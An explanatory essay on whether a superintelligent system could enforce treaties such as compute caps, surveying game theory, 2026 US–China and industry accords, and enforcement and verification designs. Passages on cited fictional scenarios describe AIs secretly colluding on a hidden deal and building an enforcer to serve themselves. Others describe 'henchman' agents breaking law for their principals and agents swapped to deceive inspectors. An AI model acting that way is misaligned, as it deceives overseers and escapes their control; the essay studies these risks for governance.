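# Superintelligence as an enforcer of voluntary agreements between states and AI developers

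## The proposal: enforce what others agree, and decide nothing else

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every kind of intellectual work. People who expect superintelligence to arrive disagree about what these systems should be allowed to do. One proposal is to use a superintelligence only to enforce agreements. States and AI developers would continue to make agreements with one another, and the system would make sure the signers kept them. It would not make laws or pursue an agenda of its own, and it would do nothing if there were no agreements to enforce.

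A guarantor is an AI system, or a set of systems, that fills this role. The idea is appealing because it seems to avoid the very hard question of whose values a powerful AI should serve. Two rival governments will never agree on that, but they might agree on the text of a treaty, and each might accept an enforcer whose only aim was to uphold that text. It is unclear whether anything can hold that much power over agreements and still leave every choice of goals to the people who signed them.

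### Why both sides race

Some agreements fail even though every party wants them. Suppose two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back. The table scores each outcome in points, and higher scores are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

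If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Signing a treaty does not help, because even if the two governments sincerely promise restraint, each will still do better by breaking its promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer falls through because none can trust the others to keep it.

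If a guarantor is certain to notice and punish racing, any penalty larger than one point makes holding back the better choice, because racing gains a state exactly one point whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 2, a state facing a restrained rival gets 2 if it races and 3 if it holds back. Against a racing rival, it gets −1 if it races and 0 if it holds back. Both states therefore hold back, and the guarantor never has to impose the penalty. Nobody has to force them to sign either, because if the treaty takes effect only when both accept it, each state is choosing between 3 with the treaty and 1 without it.

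The guarantor in this toy case needs to know remarkably little. It need not know why 3 beats 1, or whether restraint is good for the world. It needs to know which acts count as racing, and the parties have told it. (That ignorance cuts both ways. Two companies that want to fix a price face the same table, and a guarantor that looked only at the table would help them too.)

States do keep many treaties with no enforcer above them, and the usual explanation is that they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose A and B play this game every year, and each responds to a breach by racing permanently. A state that cheats then gains one point once and loses two points in every later year. With these numbers, restraint holds if each state gives next year at least a third of the weight it gives this year, which is not a demanding condition.

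AI might remove the threat of later punishment that can hold an agreement together without an outside enforcer. If one state could use a lead in AI to put itself permanently out of its rival's reach, the rival could never punish it for breaking the agreement. The case for an outside enforcer is therefore strongest if leads in AI are decisive, and much weaker if rivals can close them within a few months.

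The same problem can start wars. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of bargaining to conflict between AI systems and people, but the model works just as well for two states. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whether or not it won. War is then worth 40 to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. In Goldstein's account, the parties fail to reach such a bargain when they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to stick to the terms.

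Trust fails most easily when power is shifting. Suppose one of the two states is rising, and next year will have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. War will then be worth 70 to it, so it will accept nothing less. Its rival can see that its half of an even split today will shrink to 30 or less, so it does better to fight now, when war is worth 40. The rising state would gladly promise to keep to the even split for ever, since 50 is more than the 40 it would get from a war today, but it has no way to guarantee that it will keep the promise.

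Goldstein expects AI to produce shifts of this kind because capabilities can jump as developers add data and computing power. Goldstein therefore proposes capping the increases. A cap would slow the shift, but it would be another promise that each side had a reason to break.

### Where the idea comes from

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that promises need force behind them, writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He reasoned, much as in the table above, that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, so a sensible person does not go first. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping their word. He saw that kings were in the same position towards one another as their subjects would be without a sovereign, but he proposed no sovereign over kings.

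Hobbes is an imperfect precedent for this proposal, though, because his sovereign does far more than enforce agreements. It also decides what peace requires, which doctrines people may teach, who owns what, and when to go to war. Hobbes thought a sovereign that gave up some of its powers would soon find the rest useless. The proposal keeps the power to enforce and drops nearly all the others, which cannot work if Hobbes was right.

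The modern version starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that a journal printed in 2006, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine.

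Bostrom added that such a machine might go almost unnoticed in daily life. It could be merely "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, and leave everything else alone. He warned against assuming that it would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as a tendency to expand their own powers. In his account, every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and he lists dangerous arms races first among these.

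His main worry was that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it. When one state goes wrong, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

A guarantor able to make great powers keep their agreements would need something very like the first of Bostrom's two powers, since a party that could destroy it could also ignore it. It would control taxes, territory and the rest only as far as the parties had agreed. Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants might decide its goals, but in the passage on the subtle enforcer he leaves open who chooses the background conditions. Under the proposal, the parties choose them by signing the treaty.

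Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined the objection that competition between jurisdictions would defeat the regulation several writers had proposed to slow work on human-level software and buy time for safety. Some who raised this objection pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how far that comparison holds and set out ways in which intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. In the section "Unification by treaty" of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines several powers that each have advanced AI and could all gain by joining together. The difficulty of monitoring and enforcement stands in their way, as it does with treaties today, and he considers how AI might make both easier.

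By 2026 a bolder form of the argument was circulating among people who think about AI safety. In this version, rival powers will hand over hard power (weapons and the means of coercion) to an AI enforcer because each prefers this to the alternative.

The argument is that armies are expensive and that almost any war has a settlement both sides would have preferred, but rivals lack an enforcer that can catch and punish breaches and inspect their secrets without leaking them. Within a country, the government enforces private contracts. The American states created such an enforcer over themselves when they federated, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty for a similar reason. Great powers have never done this because there was no institution they would all trust with the weapons. They might trust an AI system, because its builders could perhaps give strong assurance that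 it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

The proposal works only if AI systems can construct the deal and political leaders trust them. Defenders of the argument admit that the first condition is uncertain. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers set by training, does not by itself reveal how the model will behave. If two rivals train an enforcer together, one might sabotage it in a way the other cannot see. Every method of checking must itself be checked. The defenders reply that the rivals could train the enforcer jointly and keep it in joint custody, and that if the settlement is much better than war, each can accept a small risk that the other is cheating.

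On trust, the defenders argue that leaders will by then depend on AI to run their armies and economies, so they will be taking advice from systems they already rely on. The defenders also expect leaders to compare the deal with the danger of losing everything, which is easy to beat.

This second reply is weaker than the first. A president who relies on the country's own AI for logistics and intelligence has no special reason to rely on one that the enemy helped to build. Timing is also a problem. Faster progress in AI raises the stakes, which gives rivals more reason to negotiate, but it also makes commitment problems worse, as the defenders concede. Critics have asked why a state that fears defeat within months would bargain when it could strike first. The outcome depends on whether AI improves the means of making deals faster than it improves the prospects of winning outright, and nobody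 has shown that it will.

The argument ends with the prediction that small agreements would lead to larger ones, and that the parties would soon give up the use of hard power permanently. The result would be a singleton formed by consent. That consent would come from whoever held power at the time, and they might use the deal to expropriate everyone else.

### The claim, and a treaty to test it on

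Whether or not that prediction is right, the proposal rests on the claim that the guarantor takes its goals from the parties and therefore needs no policy judgment of its own. A policy judgment is a choice among goals, or between the parties' interests, that the text of the agreement does not settle.

The claim is that a guarantor could have enormous power and still have no discretion, like the time lock on a bank vault, which keeps even the banker out until nine in the morning. If the guarantor had to make policy judgments, even rarely, wisely and for everyone's good, then someone other than the parties would be choosing goals, and the question of whose values it serves would come back.

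An invented treaty between ten states will help to test this. Two of the states are large and host nearly all of the biggest AI data centres; the other eight are smaller. Each state promises that no developer on its territory will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁸ operations. (An operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, and the total is the usual measure of the processing power, or compute, used to train a model.) Each also promises to admit inspectors to its large data centres. The two large states promise to share the benefits of their AI systems with the eight smaller ones. All other states are outsiders that have accepted nothing, though the treaty may well affect them.

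The two large states are in the position of A and B in the table. The smaller states have a different worry, which Hobbes described. On the day the treaty takes effect, they give up their chance of catching up, but the benefits come later, from states that will by then have less reason to send them.

If the inspectors suspect that a data centre in one of the large states has gone over the cap, a guarantor of this treaty would have to decide whether it has. That is a factual question, so the answer does not depend on what anybody wants, though it may be hard to find, particularly if someone has tampered with the logs.

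Suppose next that a developer trains two models, using 6 × 10²⁷ operations on each, and then merges them into one. Each run is under the cap, but the total is over it. Whether this counts as one training run or two is a question of how to interpret the treaty. States already have common rules for such questions in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under its general rule, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose.

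Finally, suppose that researchers find a better training method, and a run of 10²⁷ operations now yields a model as capable as a run at the cap did when the states signed. Every party is keeping the treaty, but it no longer does what they wanted. Lowering the cap would trade growth for safety. It would also favour states that already have strong models over states that were about to build them. The treaty contains a number but no rule for changing it, so picking a new number is a policy judgment.

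A supporter of the proposal can accept all of this. The guarantor would establish the facts, interpret the text, and leave the cap alone until the parties changed it. The difficulty is distinguishing interpretation from policymaking. If the ordinary meaning of "training run" and the purpose of the treaty settle a question about merged models, a guarantor that gives that answer is interpreting. If they don't settle it, any answer will help one party and hurt another, and the guarantor will unknowingly have made policy.

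### Agreements without an enforcer in 2026

The agreements that governments and developers reached in the autumn of 2026 contain far less than the invented treaty. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to put internal controls in place, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

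All of this is voluntary, and the accord sets no penalty for companies that don't comply. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, found its scope and enforcement unclear on the day, and quoted Trump's expectation that the companies would be "policing each other". In the table's terms, this takes little off the 4 points that a cheat can win. A company that broke its word would lose some reputation and might bring on binding law, which the accord says may make sense later. These consequences are real, but nobody has set their size or has the job of imposing them.

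The United States and China also held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations that month, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the White House's on these points. Neither announcement includes a limit on what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News'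 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the US and China to share methods of testing AI and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, so the two countries kept competing while they talked.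 The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

It is hard to tell what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but mentions no agreement on military use. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out at the end of November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's description, as AsiaOne quotes it, gives two versions of the understanding in one sentence. In the first half, humans take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in the second, the technology may not act alone in "major military actions". A guarantor ordered to enforce the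 understanding would first have to ask which version applies.

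## Where the enforcing power could sit

The guarantor in the table of payoffs had no location and took points away when it detected racing. A real one would have to act through something, such as weapons, the staff who carry out a government's orders, or the chips on which AI runs. The choice matters beyond engineering because whoever controls the means of enforcement also has some control over the questions that the treaty leaves open.

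### A jointly built AI that runs most of the world's chips

The most literal version of the proposal is a new AI system that the rivals build together and then put in charge. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a system in detail in a fictional scenario. The scenario isn't evidence that the system would work, but it is useful as a design exercise because it specifies what the enforcer would run on, how long it would take to build, and what would hold the treaty together in the meantime.

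By December 2027 in the story, the United States relies on an AI called Elara-3, while two hostile AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in China and more than a dozen other countries. Both sides would rather settle than fight. Neither can rely on a settlement, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to dispose of its rivals, and they might find a decisive weapon first. So the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty between the United States, China and the few other states with enough compute to upset it. (They also build in a second deal, among themselves, that most governments know nothing about.)

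To enforce the treaty, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Ordinary chips run whatever their owners load onto them, so the plan calls for new "treaty-compliant" chips that can run only Consensus-1. Once most chips are of this kind, a state that wants to break the treaty has few chips left for a forbidden training run, so the enforcer does not need to punish one.

Making enough of these chips takes nearly a year, and in January the rivals still cannot trust each other, so the treaty begins with the shutdown of about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Engineers cut the high-speed cables between the chips that stay on, since training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly. Inspectors from several countries move into the remaining data centres, and intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips, hoping to keep them below 5 per cent of the total.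 Only 13 per cent of AI compute had been serving customers, so most services survive in a reduced form, but the economy is in disarray and some people want to abandon the deal.

Operators then fit tamper-resistant "server verifiers" and reconnect the cables. The verifiers let auditors confirm that a machine is not training a model. The first treaty-compliant chips arrive in the spring. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a "speed limit" on AI development has replaced the ban.

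For the first few months of the scenario, inspectors and cut cables, rather than an AI, enforce the treaty. A guarantor of this kind needs a functioning treaty before it can exist, and if the parties can manage that, the main argument for building the guarantor is that it would cost less than a continued shutdown. The scenario's author accepts much of this, calling the stopgap too costly to last, and adds that it succeeds in the story only because people had already invested in the verification hardware.

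Unlike a ban on AI progress, a speed limit requires someone to pick a number, and the story leaves open who does. Consensus-1 is still a guarantor in the sense of the proposal if the parties pick it, but if Consensus-1 picks it, it is making AI policy for the whole planet.

Control of chips also has limits. Consensus-1 can stop any computation on the machines it occupies, but it cannot act against a hidden stock of older chips or a laboratory making a virus unless it also has weapons, or police who will follow its instructions. Under the bolder proposal for an AI enforcer, great powers would hand over their means of coercion. An enforcer with decisive force could act on any breach it found, including a refusal to pay, but it could also use that force for many purposes that no treaty mentions.

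The name Consensus-1 comes from an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, where the system has a very different role. In one of that scenario's endings, the superintelligences of the United States and China design it together, and both countries install it in place of their old models under international monitoring. It is supposed to want both nations, and everyone else, to flourish, but the two AIs have actually built it to serve themselves. Even an honest version would be a ruler rather than a guarantor, because it would have to decide how much of one rival's welfare to give up for the other's, and no treaty text specifies how to make that tradeoff.

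The later scenario's author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The author does not know whether this reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination, so the story is limited evidence.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could instead keep their own AI systems and build compliance with the treaty into each one. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, is based on the expectation that AI agents will do a growing share of governments' work. An AI agent is a system that can carry out an instruction in ordinary language over many steps by itself. A treaty-following agent follows its state's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty.

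Treaty-following AI is based on law-following AI, a proposal by O'Keefe and others for agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law. They had in mind especially agents that take over the work of government officials. They wanted to avoid the AI "henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal, even if nobody has asked it to. Treaty-following AI applies the same design to states but deliberately narrows the law to a single treaty, because agents that cannot keep to one treaty that negotiators wrote with them in mind are unlikely to manage the whole of international law.

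AI agents that are merely loyal to a government, or "henchmen", would make the commitment problem worse. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty today needs people to do the cheating, and some of them may object, talk to a newspaper or worry about what the next government will do to them. A merely loyal AI would do none of these things. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. Others might therefore doubt a government's promise even if it sincerely intends to keep its word.

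Suppose one of the large states in the example treaty tells its agents to maximise national income. The agents notice that the benefit-sharing formula counts only the revenue of certain AI firms, so they move revenue to other firms. The eight smaller states receive less, although no official ordered a breach.

In the simplest version of the proposal, a treaty-following agent reasons in writing before it acts. It checks whether its goal, or any step it plans, might conflict with the treaty. If so, it finds the relevant clause and works through the possible readings, turning to other international law or the rulings of a designated tribunal if the text is unclear. It then estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares that likelihood with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty may set. If the risk is too high, the agent refuses and can suggest another way to reach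 the goal. Doing this before every action would take a lot of time and computing power, so agents might save their reasoning for others to reuse, or consult specialist legal agents.

An agent might also argue that the treaty does not bind it because it is not a state. To prevent this, the proposal would add terms to the treaty that cover these agents and treat their actions as acts of the state that deployed them.

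A treaty-following agent is supposed to check whether an action is lawful and refuse to take it if it is not, regardless of any threat. An agent that kept the treaty only to spare its state from sanctions would break it as soon as the sanctions looked mild. In the race between A and B, treaty-following removes the option of racing, whereas a penalty would only make racing less attractive. If it worked perfectly, the states would need no enforcer above them.

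But this design prevents only the AI agents from breaking the treaty. A minister can still ask people to start a training run, turn away inspectors or edit a log. The treaty therefore constrains a state more when agents do a larger share of its work, and a government that planned to cheat could keep a small human staff to do so.

A state could also use agents outside the scheme. The proposal deals mainly with agents that states deploy, and private companies cannot sign treaties. To bind the companies' agents, a treaty would have to require its parties to pass domestic laws or to use treaty-following agents to police the others. Otherwise a state could give the forbidden work to a friendly company and deny knowing about it. Even agents inside the scheme could breach the treaty together if each judged its own small task to be lawful but the combined tasks amounted to a breach.

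Finally, a state could swap its agents, showing inspectors a set that follows the treaty while running another set in a hidden data centre. Swaps can also happen innocently, since developers keep replacing their models and each new version has to be made treaty-following again. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests checking that a model's weights match an approved version, and having agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits a random sample of their legal judgments. But if agents cannot work without the server, whoever runs it has some control over how every government in the treaty operates.

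### Rules inside the chip

Checking which model a rival is running requires knowing what its computers are doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building that check into the chips. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read everything that passes between them. If anyone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys. Its makers could also design it to destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

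The guarantee processor tracks how much computation goes into training a model. Training a large model produces a long chain of intermediate results, spread over many chips. When a chip passes on a result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed record of how many operations have gone into it so far, and the next chip adds its own. At the end, the processors can combine the records into one statement, for example that the model took fewer than 10²⁸ operations to train. A developer can show this statement to a rival without revealing the exact figure or how the training worked.

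Receipts can also show that something did not happen. Suppose a data centre can perform 9 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. Its receipts show that it spent 6 × 10²⁷ on serving customers and 2 × 10²⁷ on training small models, and that the chips were idle for the rest of the time. This accounts for the full capacity, so these chips did not contribute to a secret training run. If the receipts accounted for only 7 × 10²⁷, the owner would have to explain the other 2 × 10²⁷.

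The guarantee processor can block operations as well as count them. Before an operation runs, the processor adds the computation the operation needs to the total already used to produce its inputs, and stops the operation if the sum is over the cap. The rule can also cover merging. For the two merged models described earlier, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁸, so the chips would block the merger. However, the person who writes the chip's rules has to decide in advance whether a merged model counts as one training run, while a tribunal can wait for a dispute before ruling on it.

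Whether the chips should block anything is a separate choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements that enforce a shared ruleset from agreements that only verify compliance. If the chips enforce the ruleset, they stop any run that would break the cap. If they only verify, a state can break the cap whenever it likes, but it cannot then prove that it has complied, and the others can retaliate or abandon the agreement.

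The chips' rules need updating because AI changes and software has bugs. Under the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, the chips accept new rules only if every member of a fixed group of major states or blocs has signed them. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and a chip without current rules locks down. The expiry makes everyone install the latest version, but it also lets any one signatory paralyse the AI industry by refusing to sign. Letting a majority extend the old rules would reduce that danger. If a single state could extend them, however, it could agree to stricter rules in public and quietly renew the old ones for its own data centres.

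The voting rule determines which states have power over others. If the example treaty required only eight signatures out of ten, the eight smaller states could impose any rule they liked on the two large ones. If it required all ten, the most reluctant state would set the level of caution for everyone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Under either voting rule, the states make the decisions and the chips carry them out, as proposed.

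Chips can also be designed to need a fresh licence from some authority before they run large jobs, or any jobs. A general rule treats every user alike, but a licensing authority can switch off one developer and leave its competitor running. It therefore has to decide each case on its merits, which would reintroduce discretion through the hardware.

A gentler option is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. The owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock early, and can prove to others that it is in place. Two rivals might each do this for a year at a time and renew several months before the lock expires, so that a failure to renew would give the other side warning.

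Aarne and Petrie think enforcement would probably make an agreement less stable than verification alone. If one state finds a flaw that frees its chips from the ruleset, its rivals remain bound, and it can refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw. If the chips are used only for verification, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the breach.

In their simple model, whether a state keeps the agreement depends on how large a head start it would gain by cheating. For example, each side might get 1 for keeping the agreement, 1.5 for winning a race and 0 for losing one, and racing might carry a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. A state that cheats first and then wins the race with probability *p* can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, or 1.35*p*. This is less than 1 when *p* is below about 74 per cent, so a state would cheat only if that gave it a higher chance of winning.

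That result rests on the assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe that destroys both sides, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is generous. Most governments would rather lose to a foreign power. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, cheating becomes the better choice once the chance of winning passes about 61 per cent. If losing is worth 0 but winning is worth 2, the threshold is about 56 per cent. The model supports the claim that fast detection helps, but it gives little evidence about whether any actual pair of rivals would keep to a deal. Enforcement is still clearly better in one case, where a few hours of cheating could win the race outright and a report would come too late. Aarne and Petrie did not find this case especially plausible in 2025.

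The hardware also has limits. A chip can detect a calculation but not its purpose, and a search for software flaws looks the same whether the owner means to repair them or exploit them. A developer might keep several models under the cap and make them work together as one system. Chips without the device are not restricted at all, so a state that can manufacture chips could leave the agreement by making some without it. This would be slow, and in 2025 no state had the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips within its borders. Petrie and colleagues also warned that a very secure version could take several years to develop.

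### The designs on the example treaty

The table sets the designs against the promises that the ten states made to one another.

| Promise | Jointly built AI | Treaty-following agents | Guarantee processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁸ operations | Can stop any run on the chips it occupies | Refuse to start or conceal a run, but people can do both | Block the run or report it |
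| Admit inspectors | Can switch off a data centre until the inspectors are inside | Refuse to turn inspectors away, but human guards can | Cannot open a door, but can supply much of the evidence inspectors want |
| Share the benefits of AI | Can run AI services for the smaller states, but needs force to extract money | Refuse to cancel a transfer, but people can | Can secure access to a model, but cannot extract money |

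A system like Consensus-1 is too restrictive for enforcing the cap. The ten states' treaty allows developers to train whatever they like below 10²⁸ operations, but on chips that run only the enforcer, a developer with a legal project would have to ask the enforcer to carry it out. Treaty-following agents that work only in ministries would do too little, because the treaty limits what developers do and the agents would not be present when a training run begins. Guarantee processors fit the cap best because they can count the operations it limits.

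Benefit-sharing is harder for all of them to enforce. An agent can refuse to carry out a prohibited act, but a state can fail to share by doing nothing, which leaves the agent with nothing to refuse. *Treaty-Following AI* lists benefit-sharing among the promises its agents could secure and allows that a treaty might require actions as well as forbid them, but the decision procedure it describes is for refusing. Someone would first have to set up the payments, and the agents could then refuse orders to stop them.

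A large state could install its model on guarded chips in a smaller state. The smaller state could then use the model privately, without being able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the large state could not take it back. This partly answers the smaller states' worry about receiving their side of the bargain late, since the model could arrive on the day the treaty takes effect. They would still depend on the large state's goodwill for next year's better model. A rule that no one may deploy a new model until they have shared it would remove that dependence, but Aarne and Petrie consider this technically difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow.

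The jointly built AI concentrates by far the most power, since it holds most of the world's compute whatever its instructions are. It also requires the most trust, because all ten states would depend on it and would have no other system to turn to if they had misjudged it. Treaty-following agents leave power roughly where it was, but each state has to trust every new version of the other nine states' agents. Chips that only report give nobody much new power, while chips that enforce give it to whoever signs their updates.

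Trusting the chips means trusting their design, the factory that makes them and the process that updates them, all of which engineers from rival countries can at least partly inspect. Where the countries cannot agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc supply its own guarantee processor and its own enclosure, with one enclosure inside the other and the device locking if the two processors give different results. Each bloc could then rely on its own parts without trusting the other's. Aarne and Petrie hope this might raise the cost of the security only from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

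The designs would probably overlap. Consensus-1 needs special chips, and server verifiers until those chips are available. Treaty-following agents need some proof of which model is running, which guarantee processors could provide. Together, reporting chips and agents that refuse to break the treaty would cover much of the example treaty without a ruler over the ten states. They would not help much if a large state expelled the inspectors, put people back in charge of its data centres and began to make unguarded chips. The other nine states would then have to act themselves, as states do today, unless they had already given something else the force to act for them.

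## Finding breaches and punishing them

A guarantor with the force to punish breaches also has to detect them. The payoff table assumed that the guarantor always noticed racing and never mistook restraint for it. To enforce the ten states' treaty, it would have to infer from chips, buildings, logs and people whether anyone had trained a model with more than 10²⁸ operations.

### What the guarantor has to see

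The guarantor needs to know what the monitored chips are doing, where new chips go, and whether anyone has chips it does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat these as separate problems in *How to Catch a GPU* and expect inspectors to fail first at finding hidden chips.

New chips are the easiest to track because few firms can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies make the fast memory they use. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, and if that failed, the parties could halt production. Chips in a monitored building are also manageable, because inspectors can cut the power if they cannot tell what the chips are doing.

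Finding the chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the buildings it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. Researchers measure a site's size in Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has chillers like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In a test, one program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. Koopmanschap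 and Barten cannot rule out that a state trying hard to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would succeed.

How much the missing chips matter depends on the cap. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need more than three years at full speed to reach a cap of 10²⁸ operations. The guarantor of the ten states' treaty could overlook a site of that size for three years without missing a breach. A million H100s would reach the cap in about four months, so the missing chips are dangerous mainly if someone can gather most of them or link them over long distances. If the cap were 10²⁶, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could break it in about four months.

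Research matters because better training methods make the cap less effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, and notes that the computation needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁸ operations to train would take 10²⁶ in a little over four years.

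Their draft therefore caps training at 10²⁴ operations, requires monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s, and restricts some research. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations. The ten states' treaty does not mention research, so its guarantor would have no mandate to do any of this.

### Which methods are ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes only one approach to locating chips that could start immediately, which is to send people into data centres to count them and install cameras. Most of the other methods it reviews needed years of research first.

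*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state determined to cheat could probably get round the first three until engineers develop them much further. Whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

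According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. In the design the paper favours, a state's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints that make later changes to the data detectable without revealing the data. The state later takes the data to a second data centre on neutral ground. There, software that both sides have inspected compares the data with the fingerprints, tests whether the first data centre's work followed the rules, and reports only the result.

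Some of the tools for detecting breaches already exist. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code they had inspected together on private data, without revealing the data to one another. The hardware behind such checks is probably secure enough to protect commercial secrets, but Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China were trying to break it.

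*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting and timestamping all traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, so that its owner can later show that the declared work accounts for the traffic. The proposal does not cover undeclared data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be the problem. A superintelligent guarantor might well speed up the engineering, but it could not identify an undeclared data centre by its cooling tower if the building had none. It would need an informant, a sales record or some other clue.

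A compute cap is easier to check than most rules about AI because the guarantor only has to count compute. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. When one treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they emitted. No instrument can yet measure how dangerous an AI model is in a way that all experts would accept.

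### Secrecy, and how much checking is enough

Inspection also reveals information unrelated to the treaty. The same data centre may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the army. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that an inspector checking whether a training run stayed under a limit could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

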